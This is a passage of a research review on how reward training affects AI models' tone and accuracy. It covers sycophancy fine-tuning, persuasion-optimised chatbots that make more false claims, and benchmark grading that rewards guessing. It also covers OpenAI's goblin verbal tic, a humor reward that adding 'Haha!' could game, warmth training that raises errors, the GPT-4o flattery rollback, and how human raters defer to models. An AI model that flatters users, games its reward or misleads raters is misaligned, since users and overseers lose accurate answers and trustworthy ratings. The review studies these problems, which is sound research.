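Training a model to sound sure might also make its internal confidence less accurate. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn up to 0.5 points for words that expressed certainty. The penalty β was 0.1.

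Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 0.103 after this training, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version trained on correct trivia answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and 0.41). All three versions had similar accuracy, between 54% and 56%.

Sahoo then applied a standard statistical correction to each model's probabilities. This reduced the sycophantic model's calibration error to 0.042, slightly above the trivia-trained model's 0.037. Sahoo takes the difference as a sign of lasting damage, but the original model's error after correction was higher than both, at 0.060.

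The effect may have been small partly because the model already tended to correct mistakes. In a check before training, it corrected the planted mistake in two of three sampled prompts. If a model rarely agrees with a wrong answer, training has little agreement to reinforce. The test also measured the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, not its wording. A model could learn to use more confident language without changing those probabilities, as we would expect if training mainly changes manner.

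An older comparison by OpenAI did find that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the results. GPT-4's reinforcement learning was much more extensive than Sahoo's and pursued several goals at once, so the comparison can't show whether raters' taste for confidence caused the change.

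### Selecting for persuasion

Training chatbots to change people's minds shows what can happen to accuracy when the reward depends only on people's reactions, though developers don't usually train them for this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversations. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers in a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

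A reward model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N selection, which does not train the chatbot on the reward.

For two Llama 3.1 models, selecting among replies increased the change in opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies were more alike.

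Training for persuasion doesn't always reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points, while persuasion did not increase significantly. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not said what it changed in training, so the cause could be something other than a reward for pleasing users.

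The inaccurate claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, since persuasive conversations contained more facts and figures, and models made more mistakes when pushed to supply them. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

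These results are about the amount of information in a reply, not an assertive or charismatic tone, but they show how selection can make a cue that people reasonably associate with knowledge less reliable. A reply full of evidence is a good sign when the evidence is sound. However, the reward model here predicted only whether people would change their minds.

### Guessing without human raters

Models may also produce confident errors for a reason that doesn't involve raters. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing is never worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no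 credit for admitting ignorance.

Some errors begin even earlier, when the model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In their example from a fully trained chatbot, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

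Human feedback can reduce such errors as well as cause them. Raters who recognize a popular misconception can mark down answers that repeat it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, list human feedback among the effective remedies.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes overconfidence to both right-or-wrong grading and human feedback, but does not test either explanation. Wen and colleagues came closer to testing them in an additional experiment. They trained models by rewarding only right answers in the reading task and only programs that passed every test in the programming task. People then judged answers to 160 of the original questions.

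When the models were graded only on whether their answers were right or wrong, correctness improved, and people's tendency to approve wrong answers increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The reading model's arguments were mostly unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. The students became more confident about the programs, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better. But the models always had to give an answer, so the experiment can't show whether this kind of grading discourages them from saying "I don't know".

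The guessing explanation accounts better for why a model answers than for why it sounds sure. A grader that checks only the date gives the same mark to "September 30" and "I'm not certain, but possibly September 30". It does reward being specific, because "sometime in autumn" would earn nothing. A confident tone could still help if the grader is a language model, as it is for four of the ten benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders may sometimes accept a bluff.

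Benchmark scores also affect training only indirectly, unless developers use the same kind of grading as a reward. The leading developers all face much the same public tests, but in late 2026 their models guess wrongly on anywhere from 4% to 59% of the questions they don't know the answer to. Benchmarks may encourage guessing, but developers can evidently resist that pressure. OpenAI similarly says in its own summary of the research that such errors are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

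Human ratings could produce the same habit of guessing without any benchmark. On Arena, an answer that refused more than its rival won only about 13% of the time, a gap of 1.9 points. At a β of 0.1, the formula would divide the odds of a refusal by about 180 million. Some of those refusals were for reasons other than ignorance, and no real model changes that much. But the calculation suggests that removing right-or-wrong grading would not stop models from guessing if developers kept training on votes like these.

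## What happens when a model is trained to be funny or warm?

Developers sometimes reward a playful or friendly manner on purpose. One such reward made OpenAI's models mention goblins far too often, even when nobody had asked for a playful style. Training for warmth has made several models less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much of that loss warmth itself causes. Researchers don't yet know whether raters overlook more mistakes in funny answers.

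### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, including "goblin" and "gremlin", which a safety researcher had noticed. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and at first the increases did not seem alarming.

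The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This option instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as common, per response, with Nerdy as without it.

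The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

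Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions as in Nerdy answers. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit it learns in one setting can carry over to others.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers, some of which happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for it to imitate in later training, which makes the word even more common. A habit could keep growing this way even after developers removed the original reward.

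GPT-5.5's training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase doesn't show how much the reused examples contributed.

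OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

The case shows that a reward for style can create an unintended habit that spreads beyond the setting where the reward applied. OpenAI published no accuracy figures, so the case does not show whether playfulness made the answers less accurate. It is also not evidence about bias in human raters, because the reward was OpenAI's own signal for the personality and the company reported no human ratings of the answers.

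### Rewarding laughter

Several years before ChatGPT, researchers tried to reward chatbots for making people laugh. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. They trained several chatbots on these data, each with a different reward. One reward was the number of times "ha" appeared in the user's response.

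People then chatted with the bots and rated them on seven-point scales. The bot trained to elicit laughter scored 1.96 for quality, compared with 2.47 for one trained to elicit positive sentiment. The margins of error were large enough that chance could explain the gap. Users also laughed very rarely, so the laughter reward probably gave the bot little to learn from.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) followed up with about three times as much data in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. Chatbots trained with their method elicited more laughter and positive sentiment than the original chatbot did, but users did not think the conversations were better. A bot trained only on laughter scored 2.53 for quality, compared with 2.65 for the original. The trained bots also repeated themselves more, perhaps because they had settled on a narrow range of lines that had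 worked before. They only made small talk, so the experiments could not show whether rewarding laughter affects accuracy.

### An artificial audience

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, used a language model as the audience instead of people. The policy chats with a partner, also a language model, while they work on an office task such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes jokes, teases or complains, and the policy replies without being told to be funny. A third model, the audience, predicts how likely the partner's response is to begin with laughter, and a higher probability gives the policy a higher humor score.

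If p is the predicted probability of laughter, the humor score for a reply is

(ln p + 18.4) / 18.4

with a minimum of 0. Larson tested whether a policy could raise this score without being funny, and found that adding "Haha!" to its own reply raised ln p by an average of 6.36 nats. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. Each additional nat multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7, so 6.36 nats multiply it by about 580. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance of getting a laugh would then have a chance of about 1 in 1,700, and its humor score would rise from 0.25 to 0.59. Larson's target for the improvement from training was only 0.015.

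Real people might also find a reply funnier with "Haha!" at the end, but Larson did not test this. Even so, a policy that learned to add "Haha!" to every reply would earn a high score without learning to make jokes.

The first countermeasure removed laughter from the policy's replies before the audience model read them. But laughter from the partner also raised the policy's score, by about 0.10 on the next turn, so Larson removed laughter from both speakers' messages. Eight kinds of laughter, including "lol" and "hahaha", then had almost no effect, where before they had raised ln p by 5.3 to 7.5 nats. The filter missed three emoji and the emoticon "xD", which still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, and "(laughs)" still added 2.06.

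Larson also tried to measure wit as understandable surprise. A model predicted two replies, an ordinary one and one with a twist, and a program compared their meanings with that of the actual reply. To pass, the actual reply had to differ from the ordinary prediction and be closer in meaning to the one with a twist. Of 50 witty replies, 12 passed, but so did 13 of 50 replies with their words in random order. A fluency check caught the scrambled replies. But the combined test also rejected some witty replies and failed other checks, so Larson did not use it in training.

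Larson then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, in three successive runs. In the final run, the overall score, which also covers staying on topic and avoiding repetition, rose from 0.65 to 0.74, and conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. But the humor score rose by only 0.0092, and by 0.0148 and 0.0086 in two repeat evaluations, all below the target of 0.015. In the second run, humor had 60% of the weight in the reward, and the gain was not significant.

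The trained model did not exploit the gaps in the filter. It used the four missed symbols at most 15 times in 16,000 replies, and those uses showed no sign of strategy. It may have had little chance to learn to use the symbols, since training can reinforce only what a model already writes occasionally. A longer run or a model that used more emoji might give a different result.

Nobody rated how funny the trained model was, so even a large gain in the humor score would not have shown that people enjoyed it more. Larson also tested a scorer trained on people's ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions. Within each type of situation, its scores for conversational replies were negatively correlated with the audience model's, so at least one of the two must be a poor measure of humor in conversation.

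### Do raters believe a funny wrong answer?

No study seems to have measured whether raters score wrong AI answers higher for correctness when they are funny. Humor has a small average effect on persuasion between people, and funnier answers usually win votes on Arena, but neither result shows that a joke makes a false answer more believable. In *A funny companion* (2025), researchers recorded participants' brain activity as they read jokes they thought came from an AI or a person. Participants also rated how honest, trustworthy and reliable AI chatbots seemed, but they did not judge factual answers.

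In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to find information, participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Jokes could make a chatbot's mistakes harder to catch if they increase that trust, but evidence on whether they do is missing.

### Training models to be warm

There is more evidence about warmth, which overlaps with charisma because both can make a speaker likeable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as how far its answers lead users to infer good intentions. They trained five models to be warmer: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

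The training data came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 3,667 answers to sound like a close, supportive friend. Its instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to add empathy and reassurance but keep every fact unchanged. The models then learned by imitating the rewritten answers, with no reward or raters. The experiment therefore tests how a warm manner affects a model, not whether human feedback makes a model warm.

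Errors increased on all four tests:

| Test | What it covers | Increase in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates on plain questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates that ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. In one example, the warm Llama-70b was asked whether vegetarian foods in stores commonly contain hidden meat. It said it was glad the person had asked and agreed that many of them sometimes do.

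Warm models did even worse when the user sounded sad, with an error rate 11.9 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference toward the model.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm answers were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so training had not broadly damaged them. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

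The most important control was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and they usually made fewer errors than the warm models. GPT-4o made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors it introduced when making the answers warm would probably have carried over to the cold ones, so they are unlikely to explain why the warm models got worse.

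### Is warmth itself the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data may do much of the damage. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and trained three small models on three versions of the answers: one with the tone unchanged (neutral), one rewritten to be warm, and one rewritten in a tone that varied with the type of request. The table compares the original models with the neutral and warm versions on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used, in percentages of correct answers:

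| Model | TriviaQA: original / neutral / warm | TruthfulQA: original / neutral / warm | MedQA: original / neutral / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 / 64 / 60 | 74 / 65 / 65 | 59 / 57 / 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 / 49 / 45 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 66 / 63 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 49 / 35 / 44 | 73 / 70 / 71 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

On these tests, neutral training lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, warm training by 5.9 and training with the varied tone by 5.8. So imitating old ChatGPT conversations made these models less accurate whether or not the answers were warm.

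This seems to contradict the cold control, in which similar training did little harm. But Ibrahim and colleagues ran that control only on their larger models, while all of Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion parameters. Small models may lose knowledge more easily during any further training, as Llama-8b did in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many conversations and used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where tone is less likely to affect the answer.

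The evidence that warmth reduces accuracy is therefore stronger for the larger models, but it doesn't include a neutral control. A cold style might itself improve accuracy, as it seems to have done for Llama-70b, so comparing warm and cold models could exaggerate the harm done by warmth. Training a large model on the same answers without changing their tone would help show how much harm warmth does.

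Shi and colleagues' data also contain some evidence against constant warmth. In another experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One set of answers was always warm, and the other matched its tone to the task, for instance by being firm when a user was wrong. Accuracy on the three tests in the table changed by at most 4 points with either set. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, constant warmth lowered honesty by 9 to 23 points. With a matched tone, honesty fell by 6 to 8 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. GPT-4o wrote both sets from scratch, so they may have differed in content as well as tone.

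### Rewarding empathy

In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for empathy. An AI judge scored how well the model understood a user's feelings and how warmly it responded. The reward also included a general quality score and a penalty for very long answers, but nothing checked the facts against a correct answer.

After training, the model's score on a test of counseling answers rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. Its TruthfulQA score did not change, and its MedQA score rose by 2 points.

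This is closer to ordinary feedback training than imitation is, because the model wrote its own answers and a judge scored them. But the experiment was a single run with one model, and it didn't test a reward unrelated to empathy for comparison. The drop on MASK was only seven or eight of the 125 questions, so it could easily be chance.

### The GPT-4o rollback

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows what can happen when users' reactions become part of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

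The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can also favor agreeable answers. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) similarly notes that answers matching a user's stated view often earn higher preference ratings.

OpenAI changed several other things in the same update, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. In an early assessment, it said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

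User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. Before the launch, OpenAI gave it to a small group of users, whose ratings and usage compared well with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm their suspicion, and it launched the update because users seemed to like it. The trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on whether users liked the answers.

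After the problem became clear, OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version over about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to hold back a model with problems such as hallucination or an unsuitable personality, even if users in a trial liked it.

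## Does changing how ratings are collected help?

Raters judge answers somewhat more accurately when good evidence appears beside the answers, and links to sources add little time. But in one study, this benefit disappeared once raters had more practice. People using two simple checking methods were no more accurate than the model they were checking, and in one of the experiments they became more confident in its mistakes. Collecting ratings after people learn the consequences of an answer looks promising, though researchers have tested this mainly on simulated shopping and similar tasks. Very little of this research used answers written to sound assertive.

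### Separate questions about correctness

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which could search Google and show a short passage from a web page beside its answer. Before choosing the best of several answers, raters judged separately whether each one was plausible and, if it came with a passage, whether the passage supported it. The reward model learned to predict both these judgments and the raters' choices.

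When Sparrow gave evidence for an answer, raters judged the answer both plausible and supported 78% of the time. Such answers can still be false, because the web page may be wrong and raters did not have to check other sources. In a smaller test, the researchers checked the facts in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a simpler chatbot that couldn't search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's answers fully true, compared with 44% of the simpler chatbot's. People called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the simpler chatbot, so trust and accuracy rose by roughly similar amounts. But Sparrow also had more training and picked the best of eight candidate answers, so the test can't show how much the separate questions contributed.

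Narrow questions made raters agree more. Their agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, when they judged whether a conversation broke any of several specific rules about harm, compared with 0.37 when they judged it against one general rule. Narrowing the questions may help less with facts if, as Hosking and colleagues suspected, a rater's overall impression still affects the answers.

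### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* tested which additions to an answer help people judge it. In the main experiment, 308 Americans each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional chatbot, which was right half the time. Each response included an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

| Response included | People right when the chatbot was right | People right when the chatbot was wrong | Rated justification: right / wrong answers |
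|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 22% | 2.58 / 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 5.52 / 5.51 |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 4.45 / 3.90 |
| Both | 80% | 23% | 5.99 / 5.44 |

(The last column shows how far people agreed, from 1 to 7, that the response justified its answer well.)

Explanations made people follow the chatbot more whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But both made people more confident in their final answers, even when the chatbot was wrong.

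The justification ratings are the closest here to ordinary feedback. Adding an explanation nearly doubled the rating of a wrong answer, and answers with explanations scored the same whether they were right or wrong. When responses included sources, right answers scored about 0.55 points higher than wrong ones. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favor explanations, but it could learn about correctness only from the responses with sources.

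Even with sources alone, people were wrong about two thirds of the time when the chatbot was wrong. One reason is that 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open any. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and relevant, which is not true of every citation a chatbot gives.

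If the percentages in the table held for other chatbots, adding an explanation to the sources would make people more accurate overall when a chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. But they would still catch fewer of its mistakes than with the sources alone, and that is much of what developers need raters to do.

Visible contradictions helped too. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, more than two thirds of South Americans supposedly lived in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People got the question right 30% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% when it didn't. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. In the experiment on training models to mislead people, the trained model's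 arguments contradicted themselves less, which left people with fewer of these clues.

### Evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant can find evidence for raters, but its conclusions may mislead them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it judged only 60.5% correctly, while the raters' majority verdict was correct for 71.3%.

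The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and none of the other eight kinds of help significantly improved accuracy.

The other kinds of help failed partly because raters trusted the checker too much. Seeing the checker's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy from 71% without help to 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the checker's confidence score did not solve the problem, although the score was fairly well calibrated. Quotations alone raised accuracy to 79% when the checker was right and did not significantly lower it when the checker was wrong.

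The most accurate method used the checker's verdict on sentences where its confidence was high, and the majority vote of raters who had quotations on the other 15%. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no quotations.

By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the checker's full output made them less accurate.

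### When checking becomes deferring

People working with a model can outperform it without checking its work. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6). People who sent none did best. Many people may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

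Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right 70% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. By answering 40 questions and deferring on 60, the person gets

40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82

right, which beats the model's 70 without finding a single flaw in its reasoning. Now suppose a better model gets 90 right, including all 40 that the person knows. The same strategy yields 90, exactly what the model scores alone. All ten of its mistakes are on questions where the person defers, so the person catches none of them. As models improve, more of their mistakes are likely to fall on questions that raters can't answer.

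Recchia and colleagues also tested two simple ways of helping people check a model. In the first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Those who also saw AI-written arguments for both choices were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

The main experiment gave people more time. In it, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. For each question, they saw its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

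People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. On average, confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so people were not following the model blindly.

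The guidance was also mediocre. When GPT-4 answered a question wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer. The result might be different with expert raters, easier questions or better guidance.

Requiring people to correct an AI may help a little. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking labels suggested by an AI were right 68% of the time when the task required corrections and 66% when it did not. People with a more favorable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected.

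### Critiques written by AI

A critique can point a rater to a specific mistake. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code. It caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic were about as thorough as the critic alone and made fewer false claims.

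The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, human reviewers substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed a mistaken critique.

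Newer systems can find many errors in much longer texts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the reviewers together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used papers without planted errors to measure false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. On astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each system's criticisms were clearly false, except for two systems built on open models. On machine learning papers, the rate was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. Criticisms of the mathematics were false much more often. Among the leading systems, the rate was 30% for astrophysics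 and 67% for machine learning. Raters who can't follow the mathematics would struggle to tell which of these criticisms are right.

These two studies tested the AI reviewers alone, not whether the reviewers help people give better ratings. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts check an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 20 of 100 AI ratings were wrong, experts would catch about nine of them and wrongly reject eight correct ones. Experts also often noticed an error without changing their own rating.

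User reactions can't replace such tests. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes an AI reviewer that checks all proposed code changes inside OpenAI. 80% of the reactions to it are positive, but developers may rely on it too much. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a major AI conference. Respondents valued the AI reviews for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. They also complained about long-winded reviews and factual errors, and warned that the reviews could mislead decision-makers.

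If raters can't judge a critique, an AI could critique it for them. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 college graduates. On difficult mathematics questions, the graduates were right 44% of the time alone and 69% after seeing two answers from a model that was right 63% of the time. Adding AI critiques of those answers raised their accuracy to 70%, and adding critiques of the critiques lowered it to 66%, so almost all of the gain came from seeing the answers. Their confidence rose from 2.2 to 3.4 out of 5 when they saw the answers and stayed near that level as critiques were added.

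### Rating an answer after its consequences

Raters usually judge an answer before anyone acts on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested feedback given with hindsight. In their main task, a customer asks a chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. Only the chatbot knows the products' features.

The customer's true benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 therefore scores 0.8.

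In training, a language model played both customer and rater. One chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation. Another learned from ratings given after the simulated customer had found out whether the product met the requirement. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
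| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more useful one. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

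An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. A hindsight rating also depends on what the product turns out to be like. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can work even if they are sometimes wrong, as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulation. Hindsight resembles the free feedback in the weight-guessing experiments, which kept people from rating confident advisers above cautious ones.

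A shop with a complete list of product features is easy to simulate, but a simulator that doesn't know the date of a battle can't reveal that a chatbot got it wrong. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not use their second ratings to penalize a chatbot for wrongly talking them out of a good purchase. Some evidence suggests that the benefit still extends beyond shopping. On a set of tests for false or unsupported statements, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

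### Costs and assertive wording

In the experiment with 308 people, links to sources added 10 to 30 seconds per question when there was no explanation. Jain and colleagues' raters took about four minutes per sentence with quotations. Judging each AI critique of an answer to the difficult mathematics questions took more than 20 minutes, about as long as the online research in the GPT-4 experiment. Contractors who wrote their own code critiques took about 50 minutes. The tasks are too different to compare strictly, but the slower methods did not clearly produce better judgments. Simulated hindsight needs no extra time from raters, though developers must pay to run the simulation.

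Developers could also spend the time on more raters. With quotations, individual raters judged 75% of the difficult sentences correctly, while a majority vote of several raters judged 84.5% correctly. Voting helps when raters make different mistakes. It can't correct a mistake that most of them share, so it may do little if an assertive tone misleads most raters in the same way.

Asking raters about errors or truth is the only change to their task that researchers have tested on answers that differed in assertiveness. Raters still missed many errors in assertive answers and preferred a confident false answer to an admission of ignorance. The studies of sources, critiques and hindsight did not vary the tone of the answers. To test whether sources reduce the effect of tone on ratings, researchers could show raters assertive and cautious versions of the same answers, with and without links to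 sources.

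## Does changing the reward model or the training reward help?

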